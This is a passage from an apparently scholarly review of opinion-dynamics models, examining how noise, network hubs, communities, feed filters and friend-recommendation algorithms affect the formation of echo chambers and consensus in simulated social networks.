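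Eckles and colleagues replied in 2024 that a little noise restores the advantage of long ties. Suppose people with only one adopting friend still have a 1% chance of adopting at each step. The person at the far end of a shortcut then adopts after about 100 steps, and one of that person's six neighbours follows about 17 steps later. These two adopters are close enough together for the behaviour to spread from them as it did from the original patch. By then, the original patch is nearly 500 people long and contains the ends of almost 30 shortcuts, each of which can start another patch. The behaviour reaches everyone in a few hundred steps instead of 25,000. It spreads about as fast on the fully rewired ring, where it got stuck without noise.

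This reply is convincing for behaviour that people adopt once and keep. Domains are different because two opinions compete, and a person who converts while surrounded by the other opinion can be converted back. If people on the ring follow the majority of their friends, a new patch needs four adjacent members before each has at least as many friends inside it as outside. A single chance conversion at the end of a shortcut would almost always be reversed before three neighbours also converted. Noise that lets a new behaviour jump across the network may therefore do little to break up existing domains.

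Perra and Rocha write that their echo chambers agree with earlier results on complex contagion. With the random feed, the resemblance is superficial, since one opposing post can be enough to convert a user. The resemblance is much closer with the preference filter. By the same calculation as in the table of feeds above, a B holder with five B friends nearby and a shortcut to an A holder has a 17% chance of switching under the random feed and no chance under the filter. Under the filter, this person can switch only if a second friend holds A, and random shortcuts rarely supply one.

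## Degree heterogeneity: when hubs weaken echo chambers and when they do not

The evidence that hubs weaken echo chambers comes from comparing the configuration-model network with the fully rewired ring in Perra and Rocha's simulation. Under the preference filter, when opinions started evenly split, the network with hubs developed slightly fewer like-minded neighbourhoods than the ring. A minority that started at 20% shrank to 8% in the network with hubs and to 6% in the ring.

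The claim is therefore only that unequal degrees reduce domains a little further where clustering is negligible and paths are short. We cannot tell from the simulation whether hubs would break up domains on a clustered network, because none of the five networks has both hubs and triangles. Perra and Rocha credit the hubs with keeping the minority opinion visible, but they do not explain how.

### Why a hub keeps its opinion under the filter

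The rules of the simulation suggest a mechanism. What follows is a derivation from those rules, not a result that Perra and Rocha report.

Suppose a hub with 300 friends holds A in a population where 20% hold A, and everyone has average activity, posting once every ten time steps. Between two of the hub's visits, ten steps apart, its friends write 300 posts, of which about 60 favour A. The preference filter can fill the timeline with just 20 of them. The hub then sees only posts that favour A and cannot switch, and the carried-over posts make this permanent.

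By contrast, an A holder with six friends starts with about six posts, too few for the filter to hide any, and has about an 80% chance of switching.

The hub is at risk of switching from A to B only if its first visit comes very early. After one time step, its list has about 6 A posts and 24 B posts, so it has a 70% chance of switching. After two steps the chance is 40%, and after four it is close to zero. Since the hub has a 10% chance of being active in each step, about nine in ten A-holding hubs of this size should keep A for the whole run. Hubs that hold B are even less likely to switch, because a single step brings them enough B posts to fill a timeline. Opinion among the hubs should therefore stay close to the original 20-80 split while the minority in the whole population falls to 8%.

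A frozen hub keeps posting A to 300 people, most of whom have only a few other friends. Someone whose only two friends are the hub and a B holder receives equal numbers of A and B posts and could end up with either opinion. The hub's friends are rarely friends with each other, and their remaining links lead to different parts of the network. So the hub keeps A visible to many people without a compact domain of A holders forming around it.

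This mechanism disappears under the random feed. Of the 300 posts available to the hub, 60 are A posts, so its timeline of 20 contains about 4 of them. The hub then switches with a probability of 80%, like any other A holder.

To freeze at a typical first visit when everyone is equally active, an A holder needs roughly as many friends as the timeline length divided by the share of friends who agree. The next table applies this rule to the timeline lengths and starting minorities that Perra and Rocha tried.

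| Places in the timeline | Starting minority | Friends needed | People with that many friends, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25 | about 1,600 |
| 20 | 20% | 100 | about 200 |
| 50 | 20% | 250 | about 50 |
| 20 | 10% | 200 | about 70 |
| 20 | 1% | 2,000 | about 2 |

In the main runs, the 200 or so people with at least 100 friends have roughly a tenth of all link ends. If one in five of them holds A, about 2% of link ends lead to a hub that will always post A. The gap between 6% and 8% is also two percentage points, though the match may be partly luck. The two networks also differ in how quickly their least-connected people fill a timeline, since someone with two friends takes three times as long as someone with six.

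The mechanism would be easy to test by counting the hubs' opinions at step 500. If the derivation is right, far more than 8% of them should hold A. The protection should also nearly disappear when A starts at 1%, because hardly anyone has 2,000 friends.

This effect does not depend on old posts, unlike the freezing of ordinary users. Even if A fell to 8% among the hub's friends, they would still write 24 new A posts between visits, enough to fill the timeline. The effect could therefore occur on a platform that shows each post only once, provided its filter is as strict as the model's.

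### Domain size hardly depends on hubs in the voter model

When people copy random friends, with no filter, hubs make little difference to the size of domains. Vazquez and Eguíluz's formula for the plateau depends only on the mean degree. They checked it on networks of 10,000 people in which everyone had the same degree, and on Barabási-Albert networks. The latter grow one person at a time, and newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links. The plateaus followed the same curve with and without hubs.

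The 2005 simulations by Suchecki and colleagues also cover a network with long paths, the "structured scale-free" network. Its degrees follow a power law with exponent 3 (hence "scale-free"), but its effective dimension is one, like that of a ring. Domains grew at the same rate as on an ordinary ring, with the interface density falling as one over the square root of time. The only visible difference was that the network with hubs had more borders at any given moment. The time to full agreement grew with the square of the population, as on the ring.

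They added shortcuts without changing anyone's degree by swapping the ends of randomly chosen pairs of links. With 1% of links rewired, the network with hubs levelled off at an interface density only slightly higher than that of a Watts-Strogatz network. In fully random networks, they again saw no clear effect of hubs on domain size, but more links per person made domains smaller.

So hubs do not prevent large domains where paths are long. Where paths are short, hubs have little to prevent under plain copying, because the interface density stays near 0.4 even without them. This agrees with Perra and Rocha's results for the random feed, which produced no clear domains on either network from an even start. It is also consistent with the hub effect under the preference filter, because in the voter model anyone with a friend who disagrees can still change their opinion.

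### Hubs bring full agreement sooner

Hubs strongly affect how long it takes for one opinion to disappear. When someone copies a random friend, they are effectively sampling link ends, so the relevant quantity is the share of link ends that belong to people who hold opinion A. If a person with k links changes their mind, this share changes by k/(μ₁N), where μ₁ is the mean degree and N is the number of people. A hub with 300 links changes the share as much as 150 people with two links each.

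These moves go up or down at random. The speed of such a random walk depends on the average *squared* step, and hence on the mean of the squared degrees, μ₂. From an even split, the expected number of updates per person until everyone agrees is

T ≈ N × (μ₁²/μ₂) × ln 2,

as Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, derived for networks without correlations between neighbours' degrees. Vazquez and Eguíluz's later calculation multiplies this by (μ₁ − 1)/(μ₁ − 2), which matters when people have few friends. The next table uses the later version for 100,000 people.

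| Network | Mean degree | Mean squared degree | Updates per person until full agreement | Interface density at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, everyone has six friends | 6 | 36 | 87,000 | 0.40 |
| Fully rewired ring | 6 | 39 | 80,000 | 0.40 |
| Barabási-Albert network | 6 | 124 | 25,000 | 0.40 |
| Configuration model, exponent 2.5 | 5.5 | roughly 500 | roughly 5,000 | 0.39 |

The last row is uncertain because a few very large hubs dominate the mean squared degree, and their sizes vary from one random network to the next. Still, hubs shorten the time more than tenfold and leave the plateau almost unchanged.

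For a power-law degree distribution with exponent 2.5, the theory predicts that the time to reach consensus grows as N^(2/3), so eight times as many people need only four times as long. Sood and Redner measured a growth exponent between 0.67 and 0.68 in simulations. The agreement was less close for other degree distributions. For a degree exponent of 2.7, for instance, they measured 0.77 to 0.79 against a predicted 0.82, and they attribute the gap to the finite size of the networks.

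None of this would have been visible in Perra and Rocha's main runs, in which an average user updates only about 50 times. The effect is also a doubtful remedy for echo chambers, because it removes disagreement by eliminating one of the opinions, whereas the frozen hubs described above would help the minority opinion survive.

Hubs also did not speed up agreement when the platform inserted posts for A. This may be because a steady push towards one opinion makes the outcome depend less on chance, so the large random swings that hubs cause help little.

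### Who copies whom

The speed-up depends on the rule for choosing who copies whom. In the voter model, a randomly chosen person adopts a random friend's opinion. In the invasion process, the chosen person instead imposes their own opinion on a random friend. A third rule picks a random link, and one of the two people it connects copies the other. These rules are equivalent if everyone has the same degree, but they give very different results in networks with hubs.

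Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, illustrate this with a star, in which one hub has links to many people who have no other friends. Suppose the hub holds A and its 100 friends hold B. Each rule gives people's starting opinions a particular weight, and the chance that A wins equals A's share of the total weight:

| Rule | Weight of a person's opinion | Chance that the hub's opinion wins |
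|---|---|---|
| Adopt a random friend's opinion | number of links | 1 in 2 |
| Choose a link, one end copies the other | the same for everyone | 1 in 101 |
| Impose your opinion on a random friend | 1 / number of links | 1 in 10,001 |

In a network of one hub and 100 friends connected only to it, each person gets on average one turn in 101. When people adopt opinions on their turn, the friends can copy only the hub, which rarely updates its own opinion. When people impose opinions instead, as in the invasion process, the hub converts a friend in about one turn in 101, and a friend converts the hub in the other 100. Hubs therefore do not speed up agreement in the invasion process, where the time to agreement grows in proportion to the population for any power-law degree distribution with an exponent above 2.

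Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, tested the difference on Barabási-Albert networks of 1,000 people. They gave one opinion to the better-connected half and the other opinion to the rest. Under the adoption rule, where people adopt friends' opinions, the average opinion quickly shifted towards that of the well-connected half. Under the link rule, where the model picks links instead, the average stayed where it was. When neither opinion started with this advantage, the time to full agreement among N people grew as N^0.88 under the adoption rule and as N under the link rule. Sood and Redner suggest that N^0.88 is really N divided by its logarithm, which looks much the same over the network sizes that simulations can cover.

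In Perra and Rocha's model, users post to all their friends but change their own minds only when they read, so the model resembles the adoption rule, which favours hubs. A finding that "hubs speed up consensus" should not be carried over to a model in which posts convert people directly, because that model would need its own analysis.

### More opinion groups, but also fewer friends

One simulation seems to show the reverse of damping. Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, ran Sîrbu and colleagues' opinion model on three networks of 250 people. In this model, opinions lie on a scale and the filter favours meetings between people with similar views. With moderate filtering, up to a strength of γ = 1.4, the networks gave very similar results. With stronger filtering, the population split into tens of opinion groups. The scale-free network had the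 most on average, followed by the random network and then the complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

But the mean degrees were 9.8, 24.9 and 249, respectively. Pansanella and colleagues write that they cannot tell how much of the difference comes from network structure and how much from the number of links.

The model's rules suggest that the number of links matters. Opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model chooses partners with a probability proportional to distance^(−γ), where distance is the difference in opinion and any value below 0.0001 counts as 0.0001. Suppose Ana agrees exactly with one friend and all her other friends are 0.1 away. At γ = 1.6, the friend who agrees has a weight of 2.5 million and each of the others a weight of 40. Ana then chooses one of the others about once in 7,000 meetings if she has ten friends in total, and about once in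 250 if she has 249.

At γ = 2, one in 111,000 of the meetings Ana starts is with someone who could change her mind if she has ten friends, and one in 4,000 if she has 249. The runs lasted at most 100,000 rounds, enough for her to start about 100,000 meetings. With ten friends, she might therefore never start a meeting with such a person, while with 249 she would start about 25. This calculation doesn't depend on hubs, so a network in which everyone has ten friends should fragment for the same reason.

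The groups were also rather close together. Even with tens of groups, the average distance between two people's opinions was at most about 0.17, compared with 0.33 for opinions spread evenly over the scale. Some of these groups might have merged in a longer run; Sîrbu and colleagues allowed a hundred times as many rounds. The result is good evidence that strong filtering is more harmful when people have few contacts, but weak evidence about hubs.

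### Promoted accounts and stubborn extremists

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with a mean of about eight followed accounts per user in both the random and the scale-free network. In their model, the platform delivers an ordinary user's posts to followers selectively, depending on how similar their opinions are, but delivers a promoted account's posts to every follower. Users who disagree strongly with an account may unfollow it and follow a random user instead.

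Promotion on its own weakened echo chambers most when the promoted users posted only content close to their own opinions. In a population that would otherwise have reached consensus, echo chambers formed in about half of the runs once 2.4% of users were stubborn extremists, split equally between the two sides. When the platform also promoted these extremists, 1.9% was enough to produce the same result.

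Without stubborn users, echo chambers were less well defined in the scale-free network than in the random network, but it took fewer stubborn users to divide the scale-free network. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues nevertheless describe the two networks' results as qualitatively similar.

We can learn little from their model about accounts with very large audiences, because each time a user drops an account, the link moves to a random user. Followers therefore spread out across users over time, while the number of accounts each user follows stays fixed. When the researchers made only the follower counts unequal at the start, the results resembled those for the random network, so any difference they found between the networks more likely comes from users who *follow* very many accounts.

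Stubbornness alone does not explain why these extremists create camps. The frozen hubs in Perra and Rocha's model are just as stubborn, but their friends cannot unfollow them. A hub with opinion A therefore keeps reaching people with opinion B, and its audience stays mixed. If those people can unfollow the hub, or if the platform stops showing them its posts, its audience becomes like-minded.

### Influencers whose audience depends on agreement

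*Modeling communication asymmetry and content personalization in online social networks* (Galante, Vassio and colleagues, 2023) studies an extreme case of this. In its main model, a small number of influencers write all the posts and never change their opinions. The platform is more likely to show a user posts by influencers who are popular or whose opinions are close to the user's own. If the user likes a post, the user's opinion moves towards it and the influencer becomes more popular.

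Each user also has a "prejudice", an original opinion that keeps pulling them back. In the long run, if the influencers' popularity settles down, a user's opinion is close to

δ × prejudice + (1 − δ) × average opinion of the influencers,

where δ measures stubbornness, and the average gives more weight to influencers whose posts the user sees and likes more often. Take two influencers at 0 and 1, and two users with prejudices of 0.4 and 0.6. With δ = 0.5 and equal exposure to both influencers, the users end up at 0.45 and 0.55. If a strict filter shows each user only the nearer influencer, they end up at 0.2 and 0.8. The users started 0.2 apart, and the filter triples that distance instead of letting it shrink by half.

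An influencer who posts more often collects likes faster, which makes them more visible and brings them still more likes. Galante and colleagues find that strict personalisation produces echo chambers and favours influencers who already have such an advantage.

In this model, the filter also selects posts based on the influencer's main topic, even when the posts are about something else. So someone who follows a politician because they agree about politics may also receive the politician's views on the pandemic. This can lead an audience to share opinions on several unrelated issues.

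Members of these audiences are linked to the influencer but not to one another, so the audiences are not quite domains in the sense used here. Hubs can thus organise like-minded groups without any triangles and with only two steps between members. Low clustering and short paths are therefore not enough for damping, which also requires the hub's audience to be independent of what the hub believes.

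### When hubs make a rare opinion look common

Hubs can distort what people see even if links are fixed and nobody filters anything. If the few people who hold an opinion have the most friends, many people have a friend who holds it. Researchers call it a majority illusion when most of a person's friends hold an opinion that most of the population does not.

*Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a well-known network of 34 karate club members. It assigns an unpopular opinion to eight of them. If those eight are chosen in the right way, 24 of the other 26 members see that at least half of their friends hold the opinion.

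The effect can be even stronger in larger networks. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, built scale-free networks of 10,000 people and gave a trait to 5% of them. With a power-law exponent of 2.1, most of a person's friends could have the trait for 60% to 80% of people. The illusion was strongest when the trait went to people with many links and when hubs tended to link to people with few. It also occurred in random networks without large hubs, but far less often.

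Lerman and colleagues also found this effect in real networks. Among political blogs, a trait held by 20% could look like a majority trait to 60% or 70% of blogs. But the researchers assigned the trait themselves and moved it towards the best-connected blogs. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can occur in this network, but not how often real opinions are distributed in this way.

Without such a correlation, hubs do not create the illusion on a large scale. In *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) prove that if opinions are random and independent of degree, the probability that more than half of the population is under a majority illusion goes to zero as the network grows. If opinions depend on degree, this probability still goes to zero in ordinary random networks, but it can go to one in a type of scale-free network in which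 nearby people are more likely to be linked.

Perra and Rocha assigned opinions independently of degree, so hubs were no more likely than other users to hold the minority opinion, A, at the start. The preference filter could later create a mild correlation between degree and opinion if A stays close to 20% among hubs while falling to 8% overall. But hubs with at least 100 friends account for only a tenth of link ends, so this would raise the average visibility of A by about one percentage point.

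A strong initial correlation between people's opinions and their number of links would change the outcome greatly, even under plain copying. In a network with Perra and Rocha's degree distribution, the best-connected 5% of people have about 35% of the link ends. If these people held A and everyone else held B, A's expected share of the population would rise from 5% to about 35% within a few updates per person because, as in the star example, each opinion counts in proportion to its holder's number of links.

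Under a majority rule, hubs can carry a rare opinion further still. In a small example by Lerman and colleagues, three of 14 people start with a new behaviour, and others adopt it when they see it in about half of their friends. Everyone eventually adopts it if the three are well connected, but it doesn't take over if they are less central people in the same network. Hubs that agree with each other can build a large like-minded region, whereas hubs with the same mix of opinions as everyone else tend to keep neighbourhoods mixed.

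### Many friends, many followers and many visits

The damping effect therefore needs more than an unequal spread of degrees. The filter has to freeze hubs on both sides, so these hubs need enough agreeing friends to fill their timelines. The hubs' opinions must not correlate with their degrees, and people who disagree with a hub must remain in its audience. The network also needs short paths and few triangles. Hubs did not stop domains from growing in Suchecki and colleagues' network with long paths, and no study discussed here has tested the filter on a network with both hubs and high clustering.

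The derivation also requires a hub to both read and reach many people. In a friendship network these go together, since a person with 300 friends reads 300 people and reaches the same 300. On platforms where users follow accounts, the two numbers are separate. A celebrity who has a million followers but follows ten accounts receives no more posts than an ordinary user, and would not freeze any sooner. Someone who follows 1,000 accounts and has ten followers would freeze quickly, but would reach only ten people. Even for plain copying, the theory of such one-way networks is incomplete, and *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) describes the time to consensus in them as poorly understood.

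Being very active also differs from having many friends, although both make a person's posts more common. Under the random feed, high activity may not give a user's original opinion more lasting influence. Someone who is active ten times as often writes ten times as many posts but also reconsiders ten times as often, so their original opinion lasts only a tenth as long. If we ignore the old posts in timelines, these two effects cancel exactly, and the long-run weight of a user's original opinion is proportional to the combined activity of their friends and does not depend on their own activity.

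Under the preference filter, high activity can undo the protection that many friends provide. An A holder with 300 friends who is active in every time step finds only about six new A posts at each visit, along with 24 B posts. The chance of keeping A is 30% at the first visit, 60% at the second and 90% at the third, after which the timeline is full of A posts. About 16% of such hubs would keep A, compared with 90% of hubs with average activity.

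## Communities, and recommendations that create them

*The impact of noise and topology on opinion dynamics in social networks* defines a community as a group of people who have denser links to one another than to anyone outside it. Having many triangles is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to have separate communities.

### Triangles without groups, and groups without triangles

The unrewired ring with six links per person has a clustering of 0.6 but no communities. Removing just 12 links would cut it into two halves, but no place on the ring is a more natural border than any other.

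Suppose a network has two groups of 50,000 people, and everyone has five random friends in their own group and one in the other. Its clustering is below 0.0001, yet five out of six links stay inside a group. If the population were instead divided into two random halves, about half the links would run between them. Researchers usually generate such networks with the stochastic block model, which sets the size of each group and a link probability for every pair of groups.

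A clear division in a network does not keep opinions apart if people copy across it freely. Suppose one half of each network starts with opinion A and the other half with B, and people copy random friends without a filter. On the ring, ten updates per person change the opinions of at most a few dozen people near each border. In the two random groups, everyone has a friend on the other side and copies that friend one time in six. The gap between the groups' shares of A therefore halves about every two updates, and after ten updates it has fallen from 100 percentage points to about four.

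*Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* misleadingly presents later work on communities as general support for Perra and Rocha's results. None of the five networks they studied has communities, and the domains on their rings had no fixed borders to settle on.

### How a filter keeps two communities apart

In the later work, Peralta and colleagues apply their filter to a network with two communities. The filter hides each disagreeing friend with probability b. They call a state polarised when the two communities settle at different shares of opinion A.

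When people copy one friend at a time, this state appears only if the filter is strong enough. Solving their equations for people with very many friends and no random changes of mind gives the condition

b > 2q(3 − 2q),

where q is the share of a person's friends who belong to the other community.

| Friends in the other community | Filter strength needed for lasting polarisation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
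| 10% | 0.56 |
| 17% (one in six) | 0.89 |
| more than 19% | no filter is strong enough |

For example, suppose everyone in one community holds A and everyone in a neighbouring community holds B. Each person has 100 friends, ten of them in the other community, and b = 0.8. Someone who holds A sees their 90 A friends and about two of their ten B friends, so their chance of copying B is 2% instead of 10%. If they switch to B anyway, the filter shows them all ten B friends and only about 18 of the 90 A friends, but their chance of switching back is still 64%. So few people leave the local majority, and most who do soon return.

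People who follow the majority of their visible friends stay divided even without a filter, because nine out of ten of their friends are in their own community and they never see a majority for the other side. A strong filter can end this division between the communities. Suppose someone with 20 friends switches to B by chance while 18 of the friends hold A. With b = 0.95, the filter leaves about one A friend visible, along with both B friends, so this person believes B is the majority view and keeps it. Because such chance changes aren't reversed, they slowly bring both communities to an even split. At high bias, Peralta and colleagues also found states in which one community nearly agrees and the other stays evenly divided.

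Polarisation is harder to sustain when people have few friends. Peralta and colleagues report that the polarised state disappears in extremely sparse networks. Their example has five links inside the community and one outside, as do the two random groups above.

They also tested the theory on a real network of 973 political blogs from around the 2004 US presidential election, 450 liberal and 523 conservative. A link means that two blogs referred to each other often. A liberal blog has about 32 links to other liberal blogs and 3.4 to conservative ones, while a conservative blog has about 29 links to other conservative blogs and 2.9 to liberal ones. Without a filter, plain copying would halve any gap between the two sides roughly every four updates per blog.

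With a filter strength of 0.8 and 1% noise, the theory predicts that 9% of the liberal blogs and 92% of the conservative ones end up with opinion A, or nearly the reverse, 91% and 8%. Simulations on the actual links settled close to these values. The predicted shares imply an interface density of about 0.22 if opinions are scattered at random inside each community, compared with 0.50 if the same opinions were scattered over the whole network, so each community forms an imperfect domain.

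This is a good test of the mathematics, because the blog network has hubs and other features that the theory ignores. It is weaker evidence about the bloggers, because the opinions were simulated and Peralta and colleagues chose a filter strength close to the one that polarises most. Full division and broad agreement were both stable, so the outcome also depended on the starting opinions, and two communities that began with similar opinions could end up on the same side.

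That dependence on the starting conditions weakens if people in each community already lean one way. *Voter-like Dynamics with Conflicting Preferences on Modular Networks* (Zimmaro, Contucci and Kertész, 2023) studied two populations with opposite preferences, each concentrated in its own community. Dividing the network into communities generally strengthened polarisation and let it occur under a wider range of conditions.

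### Four communities and opinions on a scale

Pansanella and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, concluding that communities help people agree. Their networks had 250 people with ten links each on average, divided into four communities of similar size. Depending on the network, 10%, 50% or 90% of a person's links led outside their community. With four equal groups, random linking would send about 75% of links outside, so only the first two settings create real communities.

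The opinion rule was again bounded confidence, in which two people compromise only if their opinions are within a tolerance of each other, combined with the filter that Sîrbu and colleagues added to it. Pansanella and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.2 and 0.3 and three kinds of starting opinions:

- Opinions spread evenly over the whole scale, regardless of community. Communities reduced the number of final opinion groups when the filter was very strong.
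- A random average opinion for each community, with members very close to it. There was less fragmentation overall.
- Fixed averages of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When these were further apart than the tolerance, four or five groups always remained, because the communities could not merge and a strong filter split some of them.

Much of the second result follows from the starting opinions. The population begins with four instead of 250 scattered ones, so there is little to fragment. Two neighbouring averages that are further apart than the tolerance can never merge. When the averages are random, this leaves a mean of at least 1.7 groups at a tolerance of 0.3 and 2.2 at 0.2. Having few starting opinions cannot explain the reduction with evenly spread opinions, whose cause is unclear.

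The outcome also depends on how the model represents opinions. If opinions lie on a continuous scale, two communities at 0.4 and 0.6 can meet at 0.5, and a filter only delays this. In a model with two opinions there is no middle position, so the communities can agree only if one adopts the other's opinion.

But the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. If four communities each settle on a different opinion, the network has only four opinion groups, far fewer than the tens of groups that a strong filter produced in networks without communities. Yet each community is also a nearly perfect echo chamber, in the sense of a compact domain. A network with fewer opinions can therefore have stronger echo chambers, if the remaining opinions match the communities.

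### Friend-of-a-friend rewiring

The models so far have kept links fixed, but people on real platforms drop contacts and add new ones, often from a list of suggestions. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, compared two ways of finding new contacts.

The model has 100 people, half holding each of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen person either copies a random friend's opinion or, with a set probability, moves one of their links to someone who shares their own. Under global rewiring, the new friend can be anyone with that opinion. Under local rewiring, the new friend must also be a friend of a friend, as in the "people you may know" lists on Facebook and LinkedIn. Any separation comes from copying and the choice of friends, because the model has no feed or filter.

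Veider and colleagues ran the model 500 times for each setting, from three kinds of starting network, mostly with four links per person on average:

- a random network;
- a Watts-Strogatz network with 5% of links rewired, which amounts to about ten shortcuts and a clustering of about 0.43;
- a scale-free network with hubs.

Their definition of an echo chamber is stricter than the one used so far. It requires at least two people who hold the same opinion and have no links to the rest of the population. By this standard, a domain in Perra and Rocha's simulation would count only if it coincided with a disconnected part of the network.

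With frequent global rewiring, the population usually split into two echo chambers of nearly equal size. Local rewiring broke it into many small ones and left many people with no friends at all. This was strongest on the clustered network, where the typical echo chamber contained 8% of the population. For the other two networks, Veider and colleagues give typical sizes of 18% and 37%. They describe the two size distributions as similar, but it is unclear whether each value belongs to one network or both values apply to both. Hubs in the starting network made little difference.

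Local rewiring is so destructive because new links go only to friends of friends, who are always in the same connected part of the network. Once a group loses its last link to the outside, it can never get another, though it can still split further. A person whose friends have all moved their links elsewhere also stays isolated, because someone without friends is nobody's friend of a friend. Global rewiring can reconnect isolated groups and people, and it keeps linking all the people who share an opinion.

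This also suggests why the effect was worst in the clustered network. On a ring with ten shortcuts, losing a few links is enough to cut off a stretch of neighbours, and those neighbours' friends of friends are mostly other neighbours. But this network differs from the other two in how close people's contacts are as well as in its triangles, so, as in Perra and Rocha's comparison, the result does not show that triangles were the cause.

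Under local rewiring, the largest group shrinks gradually as the rewiring probability rises, whereas under global rewiring it shrinks abruptly once that probability passes a critical value. The decline is gradual because small groups and single people break away even when local rewiring is rare. Populations of 200 and 400 gave qualitatively similar results.

The effect of local rewiring on the overall balance of opinion is less certain because the paper's results and conclusion are inconsistent. In the results, final splits are closer to even under local rewiring, especially on the clustered network, but in the conclusion, local rewiring makes one opinion more dominant. The first version fits the rest of the paper better, since many isolated groups would preserve the original even split.

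People in the model had only four friends each, and fewer echo chambers formed when they had more. Someone with 300 friends is unlikely to lose every link to the outside, so groups on a large platform probably would not disconnect completely. A more plausible conclusion is that local suggestions produce many small like-minded groups, whereas letting people freely choose like-minded friends produces two large ones.

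Veider and colleagues also relaxed strict homophily, the preference for like-minded friends, by letting people choose a friend with the opposite opinion 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Local rewiring then left most people isolated, but it still produced more echo chambers than global rewiring.

### Does the starting network matter?

In a similar model, the starting network stopped mattering. Timpanaro (2025), in *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model*, let people move a link from someone who disagreed with them to anyone who shared their opinion, and added random changes of mind. Runs that started from a square grid and from a scale-free network, both with 1,024 people and four links each, ended with practically the same distribution of degrees. When people moved links at the moment of a disagreement, the final network looked like a random one.

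One would expect this if new friends can come from anywhere, because after a while people have replaced all the original links, and the new ones don't depend on where anybody started. With local rewiring, a new link reaches at most two steps, so the old neighbourhoods shape the new ones.

In Timpanaro's model, noise kept the communities from separating completely. Someone in a community of A holders who switches to B at random may soon look for B friends, and so link the two communities. With frequent rewiring and little noise, each opinion still had its own community, where it held a clear majority, but with more noise or less rewiring there was only one community. If people could rewire only to friends of friends, noise could not reconnect communities that had already separated completely, because someone who switched would have no friends of friends on the other side.

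### Recommending people with many mutual friends

Platforms can sort people into like-minded groups without knowing their opinions. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) modelled an algorithm that recommends structurally similar people, those who share many friends. The new links produced networks in which opinions polarised easily, although nobody was trying to avoid disagreement. Santos and colleagues call the result "inadvertent echo chambers".

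Mutual friends are a very good indicator of community membership. Suppose there are two random groups of 490 people, about the size of the two blog communities, where everyone has 31 friends in their own group and three in the other. On average, a person shares two friends with each member of their own group and 0.4 with each member of the other. The relative difference is much larger for people with many mutual friends. About two dozen people in the person's own group share at least five friends with them, compared with an expected 0.02 people in the other group. A recommender that ranks by mutual friends would therefore almost never suggest someone from the other group.

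In the same network, a random friend of a friend is much more likely than an existing friend to belong to the other group. About 16% of two-step routes lead to that group, compared with 9% of existing links. So two algorithms that both suggest friends of friends can push the network in opposite directions.

Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, varied the strength of this ranking. Apart from a little noise, the chance that their algorithm recommends someone is proportional to

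(number of mutual friends)^η.

When the mutual-friend rule's exponent η is 1, a person with four mutual friends is four times as likely to be recommended as a person with one, and when η is 3, 64 times as likely. A second rule favours people with similar opinions in the same way, with its own exponent β. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how often the algorithm uses the opinion rule instead of the mutual-friend rule. Users accept every recommendation and drop a random existing friend each time. Their opinions, which can be any positive or negative number, fade slowly towards zero and move in the direction of their friends' opinions. On a fixed connected network, the chosen settings always lead to consensus, so any lasting disagreement must come from the recommendations.

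Both rules divided the population when the exponents were high. Ranking by opinion produced two separate groups of about the same size with opposite opinions, while ranking by mutual friends produced one tightly connected majority and many small groups that disagreed with it. The population split at an exponent of about 1 under the opinion rule, but only at a higher exponent, above 1, under the mutual-friends rule.

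The most useful result is that adding a weak preference for mutual friends (η below about 0.4) to a strong opinion rule (β = 4) could hold the network together and keep opinions more moderate. This worked best when the opinion rule had between half and three quarters of the weight. The population then formed two densely linked groups of similar size with opposite opinions, but some links between the groups remained.

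Veider and colleagues found that friend-of-a-friend suggestions break a network apart, but in their model the algorithm suggests only friends of friends who share the user's opinion. Dantas Franco and colleagues' mutual-friend rule ignores opinions, and with a low exponent its suggestions are nearly random, so a user surrounded by like-minded people will sometimes meet someone who disagrees. This benefit disappears when the algorithm strongly favors people with many mutual friends.

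### What separates first, friends or opinions

An algorithm that recommends posts can also change the network, because people may follow the accounts that wrote them. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users who each follow about 15 accounts and also see up to ten recommended posts. Users move towards opinions within their tolerance. They occasionally unfollow an account they disagree with and replace it with one whose recommended post they like.

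Whether opinions or the network split first depends mainly on how fast users change their opinions and how fast they change their contacts. If opinions change quickly, they split into camps while the network is still mixed, but if they change slowly, users have time to replace their contacts, and the network separates while the range of opinions is still wide. Zhao and colleagues saw both orders with purely random recommendations.

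When opinions and contacts changed at about the same speed, the algorithm influenced whether the network separated or opinions polarised first. Recommending posts with similar opinions tended to separate the network first, while recommending posts by people with many common contacts tended to polarise opinions first. A plausible reason is that a post close to the user's own opinion barely changes that opinion, but its author is a good replacement for an account the user dislikes. In some cases where opinions changed faster than contacts, recommending similar opinions had the opposite effect.

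When the network separated first, runs without reposting almost always reached consensus in the end, while a substantial share of runs with reposting stayed polarised. Zhao and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of opinions that reposts bring into a timeline, which can keep groups from merging. A reposted message can also offend followers who agree with the person sharing it, and reposting raised the number of unfollowings in these runs by 34%.

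The opinion-based algorithm also created triangles, although it did not use the network's structure. In the runs where the network separated first, it produced 7% more closed triangles than the algorithm based on common contacts. This makes sense because people with similar opinions receive similar recommendations. If Ana and Ben both follow Cleo because they like the same posts, Ana will probably see Ben's posts as well.

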